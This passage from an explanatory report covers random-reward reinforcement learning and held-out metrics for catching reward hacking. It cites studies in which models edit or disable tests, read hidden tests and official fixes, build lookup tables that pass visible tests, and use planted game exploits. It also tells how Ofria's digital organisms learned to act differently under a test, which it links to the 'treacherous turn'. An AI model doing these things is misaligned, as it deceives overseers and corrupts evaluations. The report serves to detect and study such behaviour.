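J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a fair coin. In one cited experiment, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions reduced J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the maths model, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with no reversals. A supposedly meaningless reward that retains a fifth of the signal could therefore nearly match the real one, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that correctness did not matter.

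### What the 7.7 points assume

Subtracting the gain made without the correct reward (21.4 points) from the gain made with it (29.1 points) leaves 7.7 points, about a quarter of the improvement, that can be credited to the information in the correct reward. This subtraction relies on assumptions like those behind subtracting a motors-off score.

This comparison assumes that 300 steps is a fair place to stop. After 150 steps, the model trained with correct rewards scored 78.2% and the one trained with random rewards scored 65.0%, a difference of 13.2 points. Random rewards worked more slowly, so part of the correct reward's benefit was speed.

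It also assumes that whatever helped the randomly rewarded model helped the correctly rewarded one by the same amount. The models' answers suggest otherwise. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose gradually, to as high as 95.6%. Under correct rewards, it rose quickly and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. If the correctly rewarded model relied less on code by the end of training, the information in its reward supplied more than 7.7 points.

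The more frequent use of code does not explain the whole random-reward gain either. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of answers that used code from 65% to 95.6% would have lifted overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half of the actual rise. This estimate is rough because the problems that the model first answered without code may have been harder.

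Finally, the subtraction treats each gain as typical of its method, but the results of random-reward runs vary widely from seed to seed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments by another group in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes made results worse.

The 7.7 points depend less on the starting score than one might expect. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most of them reported starting scores well below those in official or standardised evaluations. Better prompts and settings could have produced some of the gains without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team as *Spurious Rewards*, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over its default prompt.

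Assuming the trained models' scores stayed the same, the random reward would have added 2.0 points to that higher starting score of 68.8%, and the correct reward would have added 9.7. The difference is still 7.7 points, but it now makes up 79% of the correct reward's gain instead of 26%. A claim such as "random rewards achieve three-quarters of the improvement" therefore depends heavily on how well the experimenters prompted the untrained model.

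### Why random rewards can help

Researchers have proposed four main explanations, each of which predicts that the gain should disappear under different conditions.

| Explanation | Where the gain comes from | When it should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | A limit in the training algorithm strengthens existing habits | The limit is off |
| Contamination | The model recalls test problems it saw in its original training | The problems are new |
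| Model strength | Most of the model's answers are right, so chance rewards do little harm | The problems are hard for the model |
| Dormant ability | The model has a skill that it seldom uses | The model lacks the skill, or nothing in the prompt calls for it |

GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one batch of responses can change the model. For each token (a word or part of a word), it divides the new probability by the old one and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a range, here 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit has no effect. Shao and colleagues argued that this asymmetry strengthens what the model already tends to write. That helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose habit of writing code is associated with correct answers, but not models without a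 useful habit. Random rewards generally failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

Shao and colleagues' evidence for the role of clipping was that, over 650 steps, random rewards produced the usual gain with clipping and no robust gain without it, although some seeds without clipping did reach high scores. In 2025 they called the clipping explanation a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they present clipping as the explanation and add that such gains need not "reflect genuine capability improvements".

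Chen and colleagues disagree. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and scores often improved with clipping off and sometimes declined with it on. They also trained a version of Llama that had already been trained on a stronger model's output. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, but then training became unstable and the score collapsed. This is good evidence that the gain does not require clipping.

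Their mathematical argument is weaker. They calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But under random rewards, the ordinary signal points in a random direction each time and mostly cancels out, while a small bias in one direction adds up. In a simple random walk, the total effect of a steady push one seventeenth the size of each random step equals the typical accumulated random movement after about 17², or 289, steps, which is within the 300 steps of the training runs.

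A benchmark is contaminated if its problems were in a model's pretraining data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and letting them continue.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the MATH-500 problem word for word | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| Gives the right answer to the incomplete MATH-500 problem | 53.6% | 2.4% |
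| Completes the problem from a newer set, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gives the right answer to the incomplete LiveMathBench problem | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen completed more than half of the problems exactly, which is hard to explain unless it had seen them before. Wu and colleagues also trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic, because the completion test does not show that random rewards work by making the model recall the problems. The new problems were expressions with five or ten steps, involving fractions, squares and cubes. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small, unreliable gains, which faded as the number of steps rose from five to ten. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

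The experiment supports contamination, but the arithmetic problems differed from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Their answers were often long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, that a model can hardly work out without a calculator. A useful habit might have failed to help because the problems were too hard. The correct reward also gave partial credit for near misses, while the random one was all or nothing.

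*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also supports the contamination explanation, arguing that meaningless rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. According to Mao and colleagues, its evidence includes interventions on individual neurons that locate the retrieval in the model's middle layers. The paper also found smaller gains on LiveMathBench and tentatively attributed them to better formatting or dormant ability, so even this account does not attribute all of the improvement to contamination.

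**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues propose that models gain when they already get most of the training problems right. Suppose that n of a group's G responses are correct. They define damage as the advantage that a correct reward would have given to the correct responses but a random one did not. Its expected value is

expected damage = n(G − n) / G

With 16 responses, the damage is 4 if eight are correct, 3 if twelve are, and 1.75 if fourteen are. Its variance shrinks in the same way, which helps explain why training is smoother for strong models. But n(G − n)/G is also the total advantage that a correct reward would have given, so on average the random reward gives correct answers no net advantage, however strong the model. The formula is also symmetrical, so the damage is the same with four correct responses as with twelve. Chen and colleagues also show that in strong models less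 of the damage comes from rewarding wrong answers. Even so, this is a better explanation of why random rewards might be less harmful to a strong model than of why they would help it.

The experiments fit the proposal better. The stronger version of Llama and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved under random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its score fluctuated with little improvement. The small Qwen model may also have seen the test problems, so its failure suggests that contamination is not enough to produce a gain. The stronger Llama's gain does not show that contamination is unnecessary, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both of the models it derives from show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

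### Two models, the same responses and the same coin flips

Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model being trained from the effect of the quality of the responses it learns from. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2, a language model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of general pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens. The later one was trained on another 5 billion tokens of a curated mixture that included more mathematics.

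Each checkpoint wrote responses to generated arithmetic word problems, and Mao and colleagues assigned the rewards by coin flip. They trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses, so each pair of learners received identical text and rewards. They ran each combination 16 times for 500 updates and tested on 200 unseen problems. The last column below is derived from the others.

| Responses from | Model trained | Starting score | Best final score | Mean gain, 16 runs | Mean gain without the best run |
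|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points | 2.3 points |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points | 11.7 points |

The run that reached 80.0% is unrepresentative. It gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained about 5.5 points in total. Identifying the best run also requires the answer key, which reintroduces selection for correctness after training had excluded it. The comparison using the later checkpoint's responses is more convincing. No run there gained more than 43.5 points, so at least six of the 16 must have improved to produce a mean gain of 13.7. The earlier checkpoint learned much less from the same material.

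Both learners were accidentally rewarded for the same number of wrong answers, so those rewards can't explain the difference between them. Something about the later checkpoint made it more responsive to training. Mao and colleagues call this *reachability*, meaning how far a model can improve from its current state under a given training procedure.

They also replaced each question with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. These runs started from a checkpoint 45 billion tokens later in training, which scored 20.5% on real problems. The best of 32 seeds finished at 68.5%, even though this training included no real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, every evaluation in another 32 runs stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contains no answers, but it prompts the model to produce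 whatever it associates with solving maths problems, and the random rewards can then strengthen some of that behaviour.

Dormant ability explains both results, but it is less specific than the other explanations because it does not identify the skill or how chance strengthens it. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may only be learning a more reliable way to produce answers it could already give. The 96-token limit on each response allows for this, since a model could improve by learning to reach its answer sooner.

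The results also don't rule out an effect of earlier exposure. The model was probably not recalling particular answers, because the problems were generated. But the curated mixture included similar word problems, and the training and test questions could share templates, so the later checkpoint may have learned the procedure from that mixture. Unlike a leaked answer, a learned procedure also works on new numbers.

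The effect also varied widely between checkpoints. In a separate scan of 12 checkpoints from the later stage of training, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. This reduces the apparent conflict with Wu and colleagues, who found no stable gain on new problems, because Mao and colleagues found large gains only in some runs from some checkpoints.

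### Ability without teaching

A gain under random rewards shows that the model did not learn the ability from the reward, which carried no information about correct answers. It suggests that the starting model already had the ability. Shao and colleagues found direct evidence of this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they made the starting model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. On a contaminated benchmark, the ability may include recalling memorised answers, and only new problems can distinguish recall from problem-solving.

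The absence of a gain is harder to interpret. In the checkpoint scan, the earlier OLMo-2 checkpoint gained an average of 4.3 points from random rewards and 79.5 from correct ones. The information in the reward clearly mattered, but the model may have learned arithmetic from it or only learned which of its existing methods to use. A low starting score doesn't distinguish between these explanations either. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints that both began at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same correct rewards, so they differed in a way that their starting scores didn't reflect.

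Letting the starting model try each problem many times is a better way to test whether the reward taught it something new. If it sometimes succeeds, training may only have made an existing success more frequent. On the generated arithmetic, Wu and colleagues estimated the limit of the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from its best of 16 attempts. Training took the model past that limit with correct rewards but not with random ones. Sixteen attempts can miss a rare success, but this result is much stronger evidence that the correct rewards taught the model something new than a rising score on MATH-500 would be.

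## Measuring something the training did not reward

A gain that passes a random-reward control may still come from an exploit. An experimenter needs a held-out metric to find out whether the intended behaviour improved.

### The test that GenProg's program would have failed

GenProg's "repaired" sorting program returned an empty list and passed, because the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. Testing it on more lists would not have exposed the fault, since an empty output passes that check whatever the input.

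The missing test checks whether the output contains exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as it appears there. The table shows what several invented programs would score on the list 3, 1, 3, 2.

| Program | Output | In order | Right length | Same numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts correctly | 1, 2, 3, 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Returns an empty list | (nothing) | Pass | Fail | Fail |
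| Returns zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Drops repeats | 1, 2, 3 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Returns the input unchanged | 3, 1, 3, 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

A length test would have caught the empty list, but programs could then have evolved to return a list of zeros. For any given list, only the correct output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. Once both properties are tested, new lists become useful, because a program might have stored the answers to the old ones.

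Few tasks define success completely. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes an agent that had to rebuild an interactive web application. One test checked only that three fixed pieces of text appeared on the page, so the agent built a static page with that text and no working features.

Deliberately broken programs, like the last four in the table, are a good way to test a metric before relying on it. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) uses them to evaluate tests that coding agents wrote for 165 applications. The applications have an average of 74 broken versions each, and each version violates one requirement. On average 88% of the agents' tests were valid, but even the best agent's tests caught only 55% of the broken versions, so a collection of valid tests can still miss many faults.

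### Four kinds of independence

A held-out metric can differ from the training objective in at least four ways.

| What differs | Example | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quantity | Whether the boat finishes the race, instead of its points | An objective that rewards the wrong thing | Faults that affect both quantities, such as bad physics |
| The test cases | Lists the program has never sorted | Memorised answers | A wrong measure |
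| The scoring code | A stricter program that scores the same answers | Bugs and loopholes in the original code | A goal that both programs define wrongly |
| The judge | An expert instead of a formula | One judge's preferences | Preferences that both judges share |

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) scores the same programming answers with two evaluators that share test cases but use different scoring code. The lenient evaluator supplies the reward, and the strict one is used only for auditing. Any difference between their pass rates therefore comes from the scoring code.

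Judging solutions by something other than the training score helps when that score leaves out some of what the task requires. Lehman and colleagues describe how Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer underground rock structure from the echoes of explosions. The solutions scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert who looked at them saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks and said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them. The criterion had left out knowledge that geologists take for granted.

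### Keeping the metric out of reach

An independent metric is no use if the system under test can alter it. In another GenProg experiment, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. One program had deleted the target files, and without them the test gave every program in the population a perfect score. A held-out metric that read the same files would have failed too, so it needs its own copies, stored where the evolving programs can't write.

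Candidates shouldn't be able to read the held-out material either. Shao and colleagues' audit of agent benchmarks describes a SWE-bench Pro software repair in which the agent's workspace contained both the official fix and the hidden tests. The agent ran the hidden tests and confirmed that its files matched the official ones byte for byte. Error messages can leak answers too. In *Rebuild Dossier*, running the held-out tests on a wrong program printed the exact text the tests expected.

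*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true score is exact and easy to compute. A language model receives some numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The problem and the test are in separate files, and the model can edit both. It earns its reward if the test passes. The held-out metric checks the expression against the original numbers and target. If the test passes but the expression is wrong, the model has cheated, so cheating can be detected without human judgement.

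Two of the trained models cheated. One with 3 billion parameters changed the target to match a sum it could compute, and one with 7 billion replaced the check with one that always passes. Both cheats failed the held-out metric, but a metric that took the target from the edited file would have missed the first cheat.

The 7-billion-parameter model did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. But when Khalifa and colleagues first trained it on 15,599 example answers from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which were cheats, it cheated on 96.3% of problems after reinforcement learning. They had followed common practice and kept only the examples that passed the test, which could not remove those that passed by cheating.

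### How the two curves separate

The training objective J at step t can be written as intended performance V plus an exploitable part X:

J(t) = V(t) + X(t)

Training raises the sum of V and X. Early on, the easiest way to raise it is often to get better at the task, so V rises. Later, when further improvement is hard or the system has found an exploit, X may be easier to raise, and V can fall if the exploit interferes with the task.

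A held-out metric has weaknesses of its own, so it measures M(t) = V(t) + Y(t), where Y is the part of the score due to those weaknesses. Training does not reward Y directly. If Y stays roughly constant and J and M use the same scale, any growth in the gap J − M is growth in the exploitable part of J. If the scales differ, the size of the gap means little, but the directions of the two curves can still be compared.

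In this invented run, the held-out metric measures intended performance perfectly.

| Training step | Training objective | Held-out metric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 100 | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| 200 | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| 300 | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| 400 | 74 | 47 | 27 |
| 500 | 80 | 38 | 42 |
| 600 | 84 | 24 | 60 |

An experimenter who measured only at the start and the end would see the metric go from 20 to 24 and conclude that the model was learning slowly and might benefit from more training. But the metric had reached 50 at step 300 and then lost most of its gain, so more training would harm the model. The full record also shows that the place to start reading the model's outputs is before the metric fell, when the exploit was already growing. Between steps 200 and 300, the exploitable part contributed 7 of the 12 points the objective gained.

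Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers who train language models on human preferences often use a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues made one large reward model the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised answers against a small model and tracked the gold score. One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one that the small model scored highest. For this method, the gold score followed the curve

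gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the optimisation has moved the answers from those of the original model, and α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets. The separation was regular enough to fit with a simple formula. But the gold model was only a stand-in for people, so the experiment could not show when people's own ratings would have started to fall.

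Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes the run in which a reward "climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell". The model answered questions by searching for information. It earned points for a correct answer and for using words from the passages it found, and lost points for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. All the terms except the one for correctness counted whether or not the answer was right, so the formula shows that the model could raise its reward without answering correctly.

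| Step | Training score | Held-out questions answered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad (no figure given) |

Verma's phrase is less precise than this timeline. Verma describes the results at step 500 as real success, and by step 1,302 the reward itself had collapsed, as the agent's outputs grew too long and were cut off. The harmful separation happened between steps 500 and 1,000, but two readings are too few to date it more closely. Verma doubled the length limit, but the reward collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit was not the cause. The eventual fix was to multiply the points for good conduct by a factor that is zero when the answer is wrong.

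Detecting a drop of 6.9 points takes a fairly large test. By Verma's figures, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500, so the smaller test could not reliably detect the drop.

### Six runs with a planted bias

It is harder to tell when the separation begins if a language model does the scoring, because nobody knows all of its preferences. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by planting a known preference. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second returned 1 if the answer contained a chosen feature and 0 if it did not.

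reward = rubric score + 0.5 × feature found

The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a bonus for each feature, once on instruction-following tasks and once on medical questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction tasks and the format in the medical ones, perhaps because the model rarely produced them there by chance.

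The reference date for each exploit came from two indicators. One was the average difference between the reward and the rubric score, which by construction is half the share of answers that earned the bonus. The other was how common the feature was among high-scoring answers. Each of 12 pairs of thresholds gave a candidate date, the first step at which both smoothed indicators were high enough. The most frequent candidate became the reference date, and the earliest and latest gave a range. Both indicators can rise without the rubric score falling, so the date marks when the shortcut spread, not necessarily when quality began to decline.

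They then tested detectors that could see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total reward, but not the separate scores.

| Tasks | Planted preference | Reference step (range) | Most accurate detector | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
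| Medical | Certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Medical | Blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |

The most accurate detector was a language-model agent that compared answers from early and late in training, guessed at a shortcut, and narrowed down when it appeared. Its dating errors totalled 120 steps over the six runs, with 82 of those in the format run, where the reference itself is vague. The monitor that examined each step in isolation missed half the exploits. A self-praising answer may look normal on its own, and the change is visible only when it is compared with earlier answers. General-purpose coding agents found all six exploits but dated them less accurately, with total errors between 198 and 420 steps. Every run in this comparison contained an exploit, so it doesn't measure how often the detectors raise false alarms.

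The model also began exploiting the two features at very different times. On the instruction tasks, it began exploiting the chosen words at step 116 and self-praise only at step 478. In the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, answers with the chosen words were slightly more likely than others to be good, and self-praising answers were less likely. Training on quality may therefore have made the words more common before the bonus had much effect. The medical runs fit this pattern, but each set of tasks has only three runs. If the pattern is general, exploits that tend to occur in good work will start earliest, while the held-out metric is still rising.

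### Counting planted exploits

Most held-out metrics are meant to measure intended performance, but *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measures the use of exploits. Agents playing a collection of text games had access to a simulated file system containing planted exploits. In single-player games, these were a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's source code. In two-player games, an agent could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The software recorded every use of an exploit automatically, so no person or language model had to interpret the agent's conduct.

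Twelve models, since overtaken by newer ones, played 21 games in sets of three. On average they used a planted exploit in 17.2% of sets, but the rates varied widely between exploits. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of sets. GLM-5.1 opened the solution in 10% and read its opponent's instructions in 60%. So a model's low rate on one exploit is poor evidence about its rate on another.

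In separate experiments with five of the models, exploits generally became more common as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding exploits reduced their use but did not eliminate it. The link with difficulty complicates the study's other measure, the share of games a model wins when it does not cheat. If a model plays the easy games honestly and cheats at the hard ones, its win rate in honest games will be high but will mostly reflect easy games.

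The count includes only the exploits that Roth and colleagues planted, so it is a minimum. It also treats opening the solution file as cheating, even if the agent was only looking around and did not use what it found.

An experimenter can use language models to search the records for exploits nobody planted. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 5,021 labelled examples from existing collections. The best model classified 93% correctly. On two collections of long records in which agents used tools, the four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest, and they caught a much smaller share of the real exploits. Those collections also differ from the others in length, type of task and method of labelling, so tool use may not be the cause. Still, a detector's average accuracy on short examples is a poor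 guide to its accuracy on long agent records.

### Visible and hidden tests

Programmers who use coding agents often give them a set of tests to pass and keep others back. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this for 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for data files to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time and the hidden tests combine the same features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. Their measure is

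gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In one case, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked them up. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program ranked candidates by visible tests, so it kept the lookup table.

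Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, and argue that a program that meets the specification would pass both sets of tests. A perfect program would, but one with bugs can have a large gap without any exploit, because tests that combine features are harder to pass. Suppose each feature works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The program passes 90% of the single-feature tests but only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the tests that combine four features, which is a gap of 24 points. The genuine compiler had a gap of 10 points.

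Zhao and colleagues' own reading of the programs supports this more cautious interpretation. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written features that worked separately but could not share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and they say this was not deliberate. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, and the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. Larger programs also have more features to combine, so this trend doesn't necessarily mean that agents cheat more on long tasks.

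Adding combined tests to the visible set reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. If missing information had been the only problem, the gap should have shrunk on both.

The gap is still useful for deciding whether to trust a program, since 35% is a bad result whatever the agent was trying to do. It is best reported with both pass rates, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. A claim of cheating needs further evidence, such as the lookup table itself. Khalifa and colleagues divided programming tests into visible and hidden sets, and counted a solution as a cheat only after a second model had checked it for values copied from the visible tests.

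### Circular measurement

A metric can look separate from training and still depend on the same source as the training signal. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained an agent to operate websites from screenshots. A second model, the verifier, looked at a screenshot and recommended the next action. Its recommendations determined which screenshots went into the test, what the agent learned to do, and what counted as success.

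Suppose such a verifier is wrong on 20 of 100 screenshots. An agent that copies it exactly scores 100 but takes the correct action only 80 times, while an agent that always acts correctly scores 80. The circular metric ranks the worse agent higher, and testing on new screenshots would not change this. The test also omits every screenshot where the verifier misses a needed correction.

Sahu and Pandey acknowledge the problem and claim only that these scores show training can install the verifier's judgement in the agent. On four faults, the trained agents took the recommended action on 14% to 97% of the test screenshots, up from 5% or less. To test the broader claim that the agent completes tasks, they used a program that reads the website's database without using the verifier. On a copy of LinkedIn, the trained agent succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and the original in 0 of 15. This difference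 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006), though results from this kind of training vary a lot between runs. The improvement carried over to whole tasks only where the corrected action had been the last obstacle, and the circular metric could not have shown this limit.

Zhang evolved robot bodies for both reward and performance under a simple wave controller. A search that selects on the wave score may find bodies that suit that particular wave. Zhang checked for this with C3, a third family of controllers that no search selected on. C3 adds a second wave that oscillates twice as fast.

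In the largest win that survived Zhang's other checks, a body from the two-objective search scored 0.78 higher than the best body from an ordinary search under the original wave, but only 0.07 higher under C3. The sign stayed the same in all three runs that allowed a comparison, so the direction of the result held up better than its size. The two families still ranked the whole collection of bodies very similarly (correlation 0.90). Two measures can therefore rank bodies similarly overall even when one of them exaggerates the advantage of the few bodies selected for scoring well on it.

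C3 is not completely independent, since it can reproduce the original wave by setting the second wave's strength to zero. Zhang checked whether this mattered by using a restricted version that cannot reproduce the original wave. After an ordinary search, choosing the body with the best wave score gave a better body under C3 in seven of eight runs, and under the restricted version in six.

### The held-out metric is a proxy too

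A held-out metric is also an imperfect measure of what the designers want. The main reason to trust it more than the training objective is that training optimises the objective and not the metric, so the metric's errors will often be unrelated to the exploit that training finds. But if the same exploit raises both scores, the metric will not reveal the problem.

Wang and colleagues found what looks like a case of this when they tested their instruction-trained models on outside benchmarks. IFBench uses code to check whether an answer follows precise instructions. Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers.

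| Model | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a planted preference | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The self-praising model scored almost ten points lower than the normally trained one on IFBench but higher on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may reward the same features as their planted bonus. However, the model that learned self-praise on medical questions did worse on both Arena-Hard and HealthBench, the medical test.

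Using several metrics reduces the risk of missing an exploit more when the metrics differ more. If three metrics each miss an exploit 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they share a blind spot, all three can miss it 20% of the time. Three language models that judge the same text probably share more blind spots than a language model, a database check and a person who watches the agent work. Sahu and Pandey had four verifiers judge 16 cases, and the verifiers agreed on at least 14. This agreement makes it unlikely that the recommendations reflect one company's model, but all four verifiers could still be wrong about the same screenshot.

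## What happens when training can respond to the check

A held-out metric stays informative only while its results don't affect which candidates survive or how a model's weights change. Once the results affect either, evolution or training can respond to the check, and a candidate that exploits it scores as well as one that behaves as intended. The motors-off score therefore has to stay out of the fitness function.

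### Reporting, filtering and penalising

An experimenter can report a check's result, filter by it or penalise by it, in increasing order of pressure.

Training cannot adapt to a check whose result is only reported, because the run would have gone the same way without it. It can adapt indirectly if the experimenter uses the result to adjust the reward for the next run. Filtering discards candidates that fail the check. If the candidates come from independent runs, none of them inherits anything from one that passed earlier, so the check keeps its original error rate. Penalising subtracts points from the training objective whenever a candidate fails. Every update then favours behaviour that avoids the penalty, which may be the intended behaviour or an exploit that the check misses.

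In an invented example, 100 runs produce 20 controllers with the intended behaviour and 80 that use an exploit. The check passes 90% of the good controllers and 15% of the exploiting ones. The penalty rows cover the case where every controller has learned to pass the check.

| Use of the check | Good controllers that pass | Exploiting controllers that pass | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
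| Filter | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Penalty, which only hides the exploits | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Penalty, which turns half the exploiters into good controllers | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Penalty, which turns three quarters of them into good controllers | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A penalty can therefore do better than a filter if it changes enough of the behaviour. But all 100 controllers pass in each of the penalty rows, so we can no longer tell from the check which row describes the experiment. Filtering avoids that problem, but only 30 of the 100 controllers pass, so each accepted controller takes about 3.3 runs.

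Filtering puts much more pressure on a check inside an evolving population, because the survivors breed and their offspring inherit whatever got them through.

### Ofria's digital organisms

Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment in which Charles Ofria studied how digital organisms, programs that copied themselves, cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to separate this advantage from robustness to harmful mutations, and so tried to stop replication rates from improving. After each mutation, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and returned the rest to the population.

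Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment gave every mutant the same inputs, whereas inputs in the normal environment varied at random. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs, so the system kept them, and they replicated quickly afterwards.

This did not require any mutant to represent the test or aim to survive it. Suppose two mutants both replicate faster than their parents, but one happens to stop copying itself when given the test's inputs. The system deletes the mutant that continues copying and keeps the one that stops, whose offspring inherit both the faster replication and the tendency to stop on those inputs.

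Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, presents the case as a real example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well under observation and reveals its real goals only when nobody can stop it. The organisms did behave differently inside and outside the test, but unlike Bostrom's AI, they did not plan to deceive. Experimenters should therefore expect this kind of failure even from systems too simple to plan a deception.

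Ofria next drew the test's inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment's. This helped, but replication rates kept improving because the organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. If an organism performs a task with probability p in each test, independently of the other tests, its chance of passing n tests without revealing the trait is

chance of passing = (1 − p)ⁿ

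An organism passes a test if it doesn't perform the task during it. One that performs the task half the time passes a single test with probability 50%, and five tests with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3.1%. Repeating the test becomes less effective if organisms evolve to perform the task less often, which they can do. An organism that performs it one time in six passes all five tests about 40% of the time.

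If the benefit of the trait is proportional to p, an organism does best on average at p = 1/(n + 1), where p(1 − p)ⁿ is largest. The best rate is one half for a single test and one sixth for five. The maximum of the product falls from 0.25 to 0.067, so in this simple model the four extra tests remove about 73% of the benefit.

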